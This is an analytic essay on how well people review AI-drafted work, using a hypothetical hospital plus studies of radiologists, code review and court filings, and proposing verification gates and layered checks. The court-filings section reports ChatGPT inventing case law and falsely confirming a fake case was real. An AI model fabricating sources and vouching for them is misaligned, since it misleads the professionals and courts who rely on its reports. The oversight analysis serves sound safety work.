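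A log of 10,000 signatures shows only that someone used the doctors' accounts to sign 10,000 times. Organisations nevertheless often treat a signature as proof that human review worked, and the policy as proof that the review mechanism exists. Better records help but can also mislead, since a doctor can leave a patient's record open for five minutes while away from the screen.

The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changes. Some arithmetic shows when this is informative. If 5% of drafts are faulty, the chance that 100 drafts in a row contain no fault is

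0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

so a doctor who signs 100 drafts unchanged has almost certainly missed something. If the assistant improves until only 0.5% of drafts are faulty, the chance rises to 61%, and the same record tells the hospital very little. The check therefore loses its power as the assistant gets better. That is also when reviewers are most likely to lose concentration, because they find so little to correct.

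### Reasons other than accuracy

Even if an automatic check caught as many errors as a doctor, some people would still want a doctor involved, partly for accountability. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that an official at the European Banking Authority wants human bankers always to be able to explain to customers and regulators how their bank uses AI. Similarly, a patient who has received the wrong dose can expect an explanation from someone who knows how the hospital produced the letter.

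That argument doesn't require a person to approve every letter. The Financial Stability Board says that institutions and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). If the hospital instead makes the doctor, who has 18 seconds for each letter, solely responsible, there is someone to blame for errors but patients are no safer. Gaube and colleagues warn about shifting responsibility from organisations to individual overseers in this way.

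Contestability is a separate reason for human review, and it is easier to defend for consequential decisions. A patient who is refused home nursing may know something that isn't in any record, for example that her daughter has moved away and can no longer help. Someone has to listen to her and be able to change the decision. As Mondaq points out, a right to contest is worth little if the patient gets no useful explanation and can't reach anyone with authority. Contesting also happens only after the decision and helps only people who complain, so it can't replace review for patients who never learn that their letter is wrong.

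People also want human judgement where experts disagree. For example, experts don't agree on a correct version of the letter about the confused patient who refused a scan at night. The hospital still has to send one, and a doctor who knows the patient is better entitled to choose it than a program is. The choice may depend on which doctor is on duty, but that was also true when doctors wrote the letters themselves.

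### The regulators' doubts

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that financial regulators publicly warned in May 2026 that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to control generative AI. They said firms should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. Alexander attributes this view to executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, but another version of the article names Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the Board.

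Bankers and insurers raised related concerns in late 2025. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that AI agents called the idea of a human in the loop into question. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do.

On 30 June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated accountability frameworks may be needed (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw this as a potential shift in policy, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing frameworks were sufficient.

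Approving every step an agent takes can require many more people than reviewing its final output. At the hospital, five doctors could read 10,000 drafts a month. If an agent took 40 steps to prepare each letter and a doctor spent 30 seconds approving each step, the hospital would need 20 doctors just to approve the steps. Breeden's concern is mostly about the near future. Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed an October survey in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

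The regulators still see a role for human approval. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report, which appeared three weeks after the May article, recommends it where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June also list a human in the loop among the features that can make a generative system more transparent.

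The case for making someone responsible for the whole process is strong, because the doctor on the ward can't fix most of what makes her review fail. She needs the medical director to lengthen the rota, add the patient's record to the screen or reduce the number of drafts.

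## How often reviewers catch errors

The medical director can give her doctors more time and show them the patient's record. To judge whether their review is good enough, she also needs to know their catch rate, the share of faulty drafts that they correct or reject. The legal duties of oversight don't set a required rate. In experiments on other tasks, the rate varied widely with who checked, what they could see and how the AI system presented its answer.

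### People and AI together, on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, most of them with older AI systems that predict or classify. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did slightly worse, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 (roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores). The combination did better than people alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

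In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results could also be compared with AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

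A reviewer who corrected only the AI's mistakes would never make the result worse than the AI's own. So where the AI is better than the person at a task, but the two together do worse than the AI alone, people must be overriding some of its correct answers. But many of these experiments involve writing or creating something with AI rather than checking a finished output, and the results vary widely. The averages show that adding a person doesn't automatically help, but they don't measure how often reviewers catch errors.

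### Why reviewers miss errors

Researchers studying aircraft cockpits described automation bias long before anyone used a language model. Tan recounts that in 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is ignoring automation that works. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from a review of the evidence that both experts and beginners are prone to automation bias, and that training alone doesn't prevent it. A doctor who accepts a draft that says 50 mg instead of 5 mg makes what they call an error of commission. If she doesn't notice that the draft leaves out a penicillin allergy, she makes an error of omission.

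*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that the 2010 review attributed these failures to how people divide their attention. Dividing it this way is partly sensible. A doctor with patients waiting checks most carefully where she expects errors, and an assistant that is right 95% of the time gives her little reason to expect one in the next draft.

Attention also fades over time. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report an occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Rare errors are harder to catch even for someone who isn't tired. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

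Reading a letter is different from searching an image, but if the effect carries over, a better assistant would make fewer errors and doctors would catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an upgrade cuts faulty drafts from 500 a month to 100, and the doctors' catch rate drops from 60% to 40% because they so rarely find an error. The number of faulty letters that reach patients still falls from 200 to 60, though it would have fallen to 40 if the catch rate had stayed at 60%.

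Fluent wording may make errors harder to catch. A word that dictation software gets wrong often looks odd in its sentence, which alerts the reader, but a false sentence from a language model usually reads as well as a true one. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language strengthens automation bias, but says none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

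Tan cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept AI recommendations more often, whether or not these were correct. But the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. Both findings can be true if the AI is usually right. Suppose it answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and explanations raise the share of answers that people accept from 70% to 90%, for right and wrong answers alike. People then accept 18 more right answers and two more wrong ones, so their average score probably improves, but they reject only one of the ten wrong answers instead of three.

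### Experiments with wrong answers

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. They all had the image in front of them, so seeing the source doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will use it.

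That is about the worst published result. The suggestions in that study were single ratings on a scale, and three in ten were wrong, compared with one in twenty of the hypothetical hospital's drafts. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result for 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without any AI.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group had no AI. The other three saw real output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with its mistakes left in. One of these groups saw a diagnosis alone, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

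| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over the group without AI | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians to find and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this very well, because radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading them when GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 was also wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so a few unusual cases could have changed these percentages a lot. The result for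 the ranked list is clearer. Doctors use such lists to keep an open mind, but the radiologists who saw one mostly adopted its first entry when that entry was wrong.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 skin doctors each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times (65%).

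In those 48 cases, doctors who thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The sources may not explain the whole difference, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, and a doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. The numbers are also small. Still, in 15 of those 23 cases, doctors gave up a correct answer after reading the sources with instructions to judge them separately from the AI's answer.

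### Where review worked

Pathologists in a 2026 trial resisted most of an AI system's wrong predictions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings of lung samples in which pathologists were shown the system's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 readings, and 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. If all 12 are among the 120, 90% of the wrong predictions did no such harm. This percentage isn't quite a catch rate, because the definition excludes cases where the pathologist would have been wrong anyway. But the system's errors, at 2.3% of readings, were rarer than the hospital's, so reviewers don't always miss rare errors.

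Dictated notes are closer to discharge summaries. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. It probably helps a great deal that a clinician who dictated a note knows what she said. Even then, omissions are harder to find, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page.

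*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in pilot projects where AI drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly every one they sent. The edits show that someone read those drafts, but they don't prove that the drafts contained errors or that the clinicians caught the important ones.

In each of these settings, the reviewer knew something about the case that didn't come from the AI. The radiologists in the mammogram study did too, and they did badly, so such knowledge isn't sufficient. Still, it is a reason for the hospital to have the doctor who treated the patient sign each summary. A colleague on duty can compare the draft with the record but won't remember a conversation that nobody wrote down.

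### A software company that doubled its output

Programmers have reviewed each other's work for decades and left detailed records. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and colleagues normally review it before anyone merges it into the main program. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. Of the 802 developers in the records, 564 had been active for at least three months. Their average output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

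The company's total volume rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The table shows how the shares of all pull requests changed over the study.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
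| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Reverts would probably have risen if worse review had let through many more faults.

The revert rate is the share of merged changes that are faulty multiplied by the share of those faults that somebody notices and undoes. It is 1% if 5% of changes are faulty and developers revert a fifth of those, but also if 10% are faulty and developers revert a tenth. The share of faults that get reverted could well fall when everyone is busier, since people with less time to review a change also have less time to notice later that it was wrong.

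Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repair old faults or new faults in AI-written code. They found that a developer whose AI-written change had just been merged was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the next two weeks than a new feature. But some faults, such as security holes, take much longer than two weeks to surface.

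It's also possible that the AI reviewers caught the faults that people had stopped catching. The software would then be as good as before, but not because of human review. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues say. It can't show whether human reviewers still catch the same share of faults, because nobody knows how many faults there were.

Estimates of how often code goes unreviewed depend on whether researchers count pull requests or projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review, while *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Both can be true because a few busy projects can supply most of the pull requests. Projects that skipped review seemed to choose by risk, skipping it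 for 69% of AI agents' changes to tests but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes.

In data from 224 organisations, Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific developers more than a general willingness to trust AI-written code.

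### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers submitted a filing that relied on six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One had used ChatGPT for the research and asked it whether a case was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. The other signed the filing without reading the decisions. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Many others have since done the same. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material, and it had passed 500 entries by November 2025. Many entries concern people who represented themselves, so no lawyer reviewed the material.

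In most of these filings, the errors probably got through because nobody checked, not because a check failed. A lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database in a minute or two, and a decision that doesn't exist won't be there. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own citation provides no new evidence, just as the doctor who sees only the assistant's note about the dose has none. A real decision that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, because somebody has to read it and understand it.

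The database can't provide a catch rate because it contains only fabrications that a judge or an opponent noticed, not those that a careful lawyer deleted before filing. Nobody knows how many filings used AI and were correct. The cases do show that a qualified professional can sign a filing without checking it, even at the risk of a fine and public embarrassment.

### What careful reading costs

If the hospital's doctors spend six minutes on each draft, they need 1,000 hours a month to review 10,000 drafts, which is full-time work for six doctors. At two minutes per draft, they need 333 hours, or two full-time doctors.

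Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the 500 faulty drafts when they spend six minutes on each draft, and 30% when they spend two. Both figures are invented, and the hospital would have to measure its own. The slower review catches 300 faulty drafts and the faster one 150, so the extra 667 hours catch 150 more, at about 4.4 hours each. If a faulty letter has a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm, the extra time prevents 0.75 serious harms a month. Four full-time doctors might prevent more harm by treating patients, so the managers have to decide how to use the doctors' time.

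As the assistant improves, reviewers spend more time reading for each error they catch. If 100 drafts are faulty and reviewers catch the error in 40% of them, they catch 40 errors in the 1,000 hours, or one for every 25 hours of reading.

Reviewing AI drafts may also save less time than it seems to. If a doctor needs ten minutes to write a summary, 10,000 summaries take 1,667 hours. Reviewing drafts at six minutes each saves 40% of that time, but if a proper check against the record takes ten minutes, it saves nothing. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing an AI draft of a reply to a patient than writing the reply themselves.

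Hospital staff can waste time reading drafts that nobody needs. At a New York health system described in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that went unanswered. The 75 health professionals in the study used 19.4% of the drafts.

### Ways to raise the catch rate

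There is little evidence that it matters much whether reviewers form their own judgement before or after they see the AI's, although forming it first is a popular idea. It gives a doctor who has already written down "5 mg" something to compare with the draft's 50 mg. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion first or second. All the skin doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI. If a doctor at the hospital wrote a whole summary before reading the draft, she would also lose the time that the assistant was supposed to save, but she could note the main diagnosis and the doses first in a few seconds.

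Showing sources gives reviewers useful information. In the same study, the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated them saw support in at least one source, and on 65.8% of the other questions. But a source that looks relevant and doesn't support the claim can mislead reviewers. A link to the exact prescription entry is safer than a link to a twenty-page record, because the doctor can see at once whether the number matches. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check.

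Software can also withhold the AI's answer when its confidence is low and leave the case to a person. A study cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found that this reduces the overall damage from automation bias but increases false negatives, where a reader misses something that is there. Perhaps readers take a missing answer as a sign that there is nothing to find. If the hospital sends doubtful drafts to a senior doctor, it should tell her why each one is doubtful.

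Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than having people check all of it. In a 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, even compared with the better of the two working alone. They warn that this is an association, since the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

Some other measures have done little. Experience weakened the effect of wrong suggestions on the radiologists but didn't remove it. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, visual explanations didn't cancel the harm from systematically biased advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased output removed much of the benefit doctors got from a language model, and additional reasoning didn't restore it.

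Planting known errors among the drafts would let the hospital measure its catch rate and might also raise it. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. Planting errors makes them less rare, and reviewers who learn what they missed get feedback they would otherwise never receive. We don't yet know whether this improves the review of AI-written text, because the experiments described here used planted errors only to measure performance.

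Planting errors would be worthwhile just to measure the catch rate. If the true rate is near 60%, about 92 planted errors are enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. At six minutes a draft, that takes the doctors about nine hours of reading, plus the time to write convincing errors. The hospital's software must also keep a list of the planted errors and, before each letter goes out, remove any that the doctors missed.

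## Combining the three in one workflow

A doctor who has six minutes to check a letter spends some of that time comparing numbers with the record. A program can do that better, so the hospital could give it that job and leave the rest of the checking to the doctor. The hospital first has to decide how to check each part of the letter, because no single method suits all of it.

### Choosing a gate for each part

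Tan first splits a job into units, each small enough that one arrangement suits the whole unit. The hypothetical hospital might split its discharge summary like this.

| Part of the letter | What the AI does | What decides release | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication table | Nothing | Software copies it from the prescription record | A pharmacist fills it in |
| Doses mentioned in sentences | Writes them | A program compares them with the record | A new draft, then a doctor |
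| Readability | Writes the text | A score calibrated on patients' ratings of a sample | A doctor rewrites the text |
| Account of the stay | Drafts it | The doctor who treated the patient accepts or changes it | The doctor writes it |
| Advice on long-term treatment | Lists options | A doctor writes the advice | A senior doctor writes it |
| Suspected violence at home | Nothing | A doctor writes this part | A senior doctor writes it |

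A gate counts as a safeguard only once it is in place. Until someone writes a program to check follow-up appointments, a doctor checks them, and the staff record the program as a goal.

For each part, Tan keeps a record of the requirement, the approved specification and its version, the gate, the fallback, and the evidence for every condition. If any of that evidence is missing, people do that part without the AI, as they did before. The hospital sends out the letter only when every part has passed its gate or come from a fallback.

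Tan warns that if reviewers look only at what the automatic checks leave over, nobody checks anything that falls between the two. Suppose the program recognises "5 mg twice a day" but not "half her usual tablet". A doctor who hears that the program checks doses may skip both phrases, and then nobody checks the half tablet. The claim that the automatic and human checks together cover the whole letter therefore needs its own evidence, and usually a person has to judge it.

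The separate records also don't show how often the whole letter is right. If each of three parts is right in 99% of letters, all three are right in between 97% and 99%, depending on how often the errors fall in the same letters. Tan makes no claim about a workflow as a whole, so the hospital has to assess it under its risk-management framework. The medical director estimates the harm from all the parts together, compares it with the tolerance, and signs for the risk that remains.

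### Comparing a gate with the people it replaces

Before the hospital lets a gate release drafts that no doctor reads, it should ask whether patients would do better if doctors wrote those letters. Tan derives a formula for this. Write a for the share of drafts that the gate releases, e for the share of those that are faulty, and q for the share of the same cases in which doctors working without AI would have sent a faulty letter. The change in the share of good letters is

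a × (q − e)

If the verifier is sound, e includes only drafts that satisfy the specification but fail the requirement. If the specification were also perfect, e would be zero and the gate could not do worse than the doctors, but people can rarely show that a specification is perfect.

It is easy to use the wrong q, such as the doctors' error rate on all letters instead of their rate on the letters the gate releases. Suppose doctors write all 10,000 of a hospital's letters and 250 (2.5%) are faulty, with 90 among the 9,000 routine letters and 160 among the 1,000 complicated ones. A gate then releases AI drafts for the routine cases, and 108 of them (1.2%) are faulty. That is less than half the doctors' overall rate, but higher than their 1% rate on the same routine cases. If doctors still write the complicated letters, the hospital sends out 268 faulty letters instead of 250.

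The formula also assumes that doctors handle rejected cases as well as they would have without the AI. A doctor who has just read a rejected draft may repeat its mistake. Hiding the draft from her probably helps, but it doesn't prove that the assumption holds. Tan offers no such comparison for letters that a doctor reads and accepts, because that doctor has also seen the draft and nobody has bounded her error rate.

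### Where people work instead

When programs check the outputs, people spend more of their time approving specifications before the work starts and settling the cases that the checks leave open.

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool meant to let people who can't program do the first job. The team began with about 200 failures from each of two models on difficult Python tasks. In more than four-fifths of the failures, a reader could see the fault in a plain-English description of what the program did. Vague requests caused 44% to 47% of these visible faults, more than any other cause. In these cases, the model had made a plausible choice the user didn't want, such as dropping records the user expected to keep.

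The tool uses fixed rules to turn most of a program into structured English, and a language model writes the rest. A language model then compares this description with the user's request and generates questions for the user about likely mismatches. The user might confirm, for example, that a sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the original. Finally, a program called CrossHair searches for inputs that break the confirmed statements. It searches only up to a limit, so finding none is stronger evidence than passing ordinary tests but doesn't prove that the statements hold for every input.

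With this tool, the share of tasks solved rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. But in the large experiment, a language model that had the correct solution played the user. The experiment therefore shows what someone who knows exactly what they want could achieve, while many users find out what they want only when they see something wrong. Yuan and colleagues also tested the tool with eight people on eight tasks.

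Approval is also of little use if what was approved can change afterwards. A doctor might approve a message to a patient, and the assistant might then send a slightly different one. *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that prevents such changes while turning questions about company data into charts. When the model proposes a database query, ordinary software computes a fingerprint of the exact request, a short code that changes if any detail of the request does. The user's approval applies only to that fingerprint, and the software deletes it after one use, whether or not the query succeeds. In one test, the database rejected a query, the model corrected it, and the corrected query needed a new approval.

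Wu and colleagues also deliberately introduced ten faults, such as changed requests and failed attempts to save the system's state. The software responded as specified each time, and no unapproved action reached the outside world. However, the same researcher built and evaluated the prototype, and ten chosen faults can't establish a failure rate. The mechanism is still simple, and the hospital could copy it by binding each signature to the exact text of the letter. If the assistant shortened a sentence after the doctor signed, she would have to sign again. The hospital could then be confident that a doctor had signed this version, but it couldn't be sure that she had read it.

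### A wing spar in 17 units

Tan tried the whole procedure on the structural analysis of a 2.4-metre aluminium segment of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. The aim was to determine whether the segment met set limits on stress and buckling. Before the run, Tan fixed the criteria, the tools and the arrangement for each of 17 units.

| Arrangement | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI output that a program admits | 1 | Code that draws the spar's shape |
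| Established software, no AI | 6 | Calculating the stresses |
| AI draft that a person accepts or rejects | 4 | The acceptance criteria |
| AI advice, with a person deciding | 6 | Interpreting the results |

The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code for the shape without seeing the checking program or a correct example. The checking program ran the code and made 23 checks on the resulting shape, such as the number of faces and the positions of the holes, which had to be accurate to within a thousandth of a millimetre. In earlier tests, this program had rejected all 15 shapes that Tan deliberately spoiled, including one with a hole a millimetre out of place. The AI's first attempt passed all 23 checks. If it had failed three times, an engineer's code would have had to pass the same checks.

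The stress criteria were harder to settle. Engineers calculate stress by dividing a shape into small elements, and the result should change less as the elements get smaller. Tan's rule accepted a stress figure only if it changed by no more than 5% between the medium elements and the finest. For the flanges, the strips along the top and bottom of the spar, the highest stress under the largest load was 182.6 megapascals with medium elements and 246.5 with the finest. The first figure is 25.9% below the second, so the result failed Tan's 5% limit. Although 246.5 is only about half the 469 megapascals at which the metal starts to deform permanently, it is not a reliable estimate because the calculated stress was still rising quickly as the elements got smaller.

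The software therefore marked all four stress criteria as not converged, and Tan referred them to engineering judgement. The buckling criteria passed because their results had converged and were more than three times the required minimum.

The specification had a gap. Tan had expected a misleading stress peak where the spar is clamped and had excluded that region in advance. Outside that region, the highest stress appeared at the other end, where the model applies the load, and no exclusion covered it. Tan recorded the gap and did not change the rule after the run, although adding an exclusion would have been tempting, especially since the stress in the middle of the flange changed by only 0.2%. Any better rule would have to wait for a new run.

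The study covers one run by one person, who also approved the criteria and made the judgements. A single success is almost no evidence of how often the AI would pass the checks. The study includes no statistical gate, nobody measured whether the AI saved time, and Tan doesn't claim that the spar is safe. The study does show that a team can follow the procedure, and that the procedure can hold back a result that looks good. It also shows that much human work can remain, since a person had to accept or decide something in ten of the 17 units.

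### Oversight that depends on the consequences

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes another way to divide the work, which is to sort tasks by how much harm a mistake could do. The proposal is for regulated firms, such as banks, whose AI agents write software.

If code at Kang's fictional bank affects something for which regulators require human oversight, for example by lowering the threshold for a loan, a person approves the agent's plan before it writes anything and approves the finished code before the bank uses it. If the code affects customers in other ways, for example by adding a date filter to the mobile app, the agent writes and tests it alone, but in most cases a person must approve its release. The agent can release code for internal tools without approval, and software watches for problems.

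Kang estimates that firms would keep 84% to 97% of the speed of unsupervised agents. This comes from assumptions, not from measurements at any firm. The lower figure assumes that 60% of tasks get the lightest oversight and keep 95% of their speed, 25% get the middle level and keep 80%, and 15% get the strictest and keep 45%:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.45 ≈ 0.84

A firm with more high-risk work, or with slower approvers, would get a lower figure.

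The sorting procedure also has a flaw that can give a riskier task less oversight. It checks whether the code directly affects customers before it checks how certain the classification is. An internal task with an uncertain classification gets the strictest oversight, but if the same task also affected customers directly, it would get only the middle level, because the procedure would stop before the uncertainty check. This contradicts Kang's claims that raising any of a task's risks never reduces its oversight and that uncertain cases go to the strictest level. Moving the uncertainty check to the beginning would fix the flaw.

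A firm may move a kind of task to a lighter level after at least 20 releases in a row without a problem, if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of the changes and the compliance staff agree. Twenty releases is a small sample, since code that fails one time in eight would still pass 20 in a row about 7% of the time.

Kang's levels depend on the consequences of a mistake, while Tan's gates depend on which checks are available. A hospital needs to consider both. Kang's strictest level relies on a person's approval, and that person may miss many errors, so serious consequences are also a reason to look for a stronger check.

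### How functional safety sets the evidence

Engineers who build safety equipment have long required stronger evidence where a failure would do more harm. Their field is called functional safety, and its main international standard, IEC 61508, applies to electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high.

The engineers first work out how much the system must reduce the risk, which sets its safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A shutdown system that the plant rarely needs may fail up to one in ten times it is needed at level 1, but no more than one in 10,000 times at level 4. The level also determines how the engineers should develop the software. The standard recommends formal methods for specifying software at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at level 4, where a team that doesn't use them must justify the decision. The invented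 hospital's doctors miss 40% of faulty drafts, so they would not reach even level 1, although the standard covers equipment and not people.

The aviation standard DO-178C sets out what a developer must do before regulators will accept software on an aircraft. How much it requires depends on what would happen if the software failed.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
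|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, showing that it can change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | Every high-level requirement |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, lets developers use proofs for some objectives that they would otherwise meet with reviews or tests. They have to show that the method is sound and justify its assumptions. They still have to run some tests on the aircraft's actual computer, because a proof about the code doesn't cover the hardware.

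Checking tools also need evidence that they work. Tan notes that in aviation, the evidence required for a tool depends on how it could affect the software and how critical that software is. The hospital could apply the same principle to its dose checker. The checker needs some testing if it only highlights doubtful doses for a doctor who still reads everything, but much better evidence that it is right if doctors rely on it instead of checking doses themselves.

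These standards suit the dose checker better than the language model, because their methods assume a fixed program that engineers can examine before use. The dose checker serves as a guard that checks the model's outputs. Tan cites Bloomfield and Rushby, who argue that when engineers can't get strong assurance for a machine-learning component, the system around it should compensate, for instance with such a guard.

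### Two layers in the invented hospital

Of the hospital's 10,000 monthly drafts, 500 are faulty, and 200 of these have a wrong dose. A realistic checker can't parse every phrase, so suppose its specification covers only doses in a standard form, such as "5 mg", and it stops 150 of the 200. It misses the other 50, which use phrases like "half her usual tablet". The checker is still sound, because those phrases fall outside its specification.

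This leaves 350 faulty drafts for the doctors. Assume that the fallback corrects the 150 that the program stopped. The number of faulty letters released is

500 × P(program misses) × P(doctor misses, given that the program missed)

The program misses 70% of the faulty letters. If the doctors still miss 40% of those, the hospital releases 500 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 140 faulty letters a month, compared with 200 without the program.

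The managers tolerate 0.5 serious harms a month. Their working guess is that one faulty letter in 200 causes serious harm, so they can release at most 100 faulty letters a month. The table shows how the result depends on what the doctors do with the remaining 350.

| Share of the 350 that doctors catch | Faulty letters released |
|---|---|
| 71% | 100, the most that the tolerance allows |
| 60% | 140 |
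| 45% | about 193 |
| 43% | 200, the same as without the program |
| 40% | 210 |

If trust in the program lowers the doctors' catch rate from 60% to 45%, nearly all the benefit disappears. Below about 43%, patients would be safer without the program.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers increasingly use several safeguards in layers, an approach called defence in depth. They illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The layers help less if the holes line up, meaning that the safeguards miss the same problems. The figure of 140 is correct only if doctors catch the same share of the 350 as they caught of the original 500.

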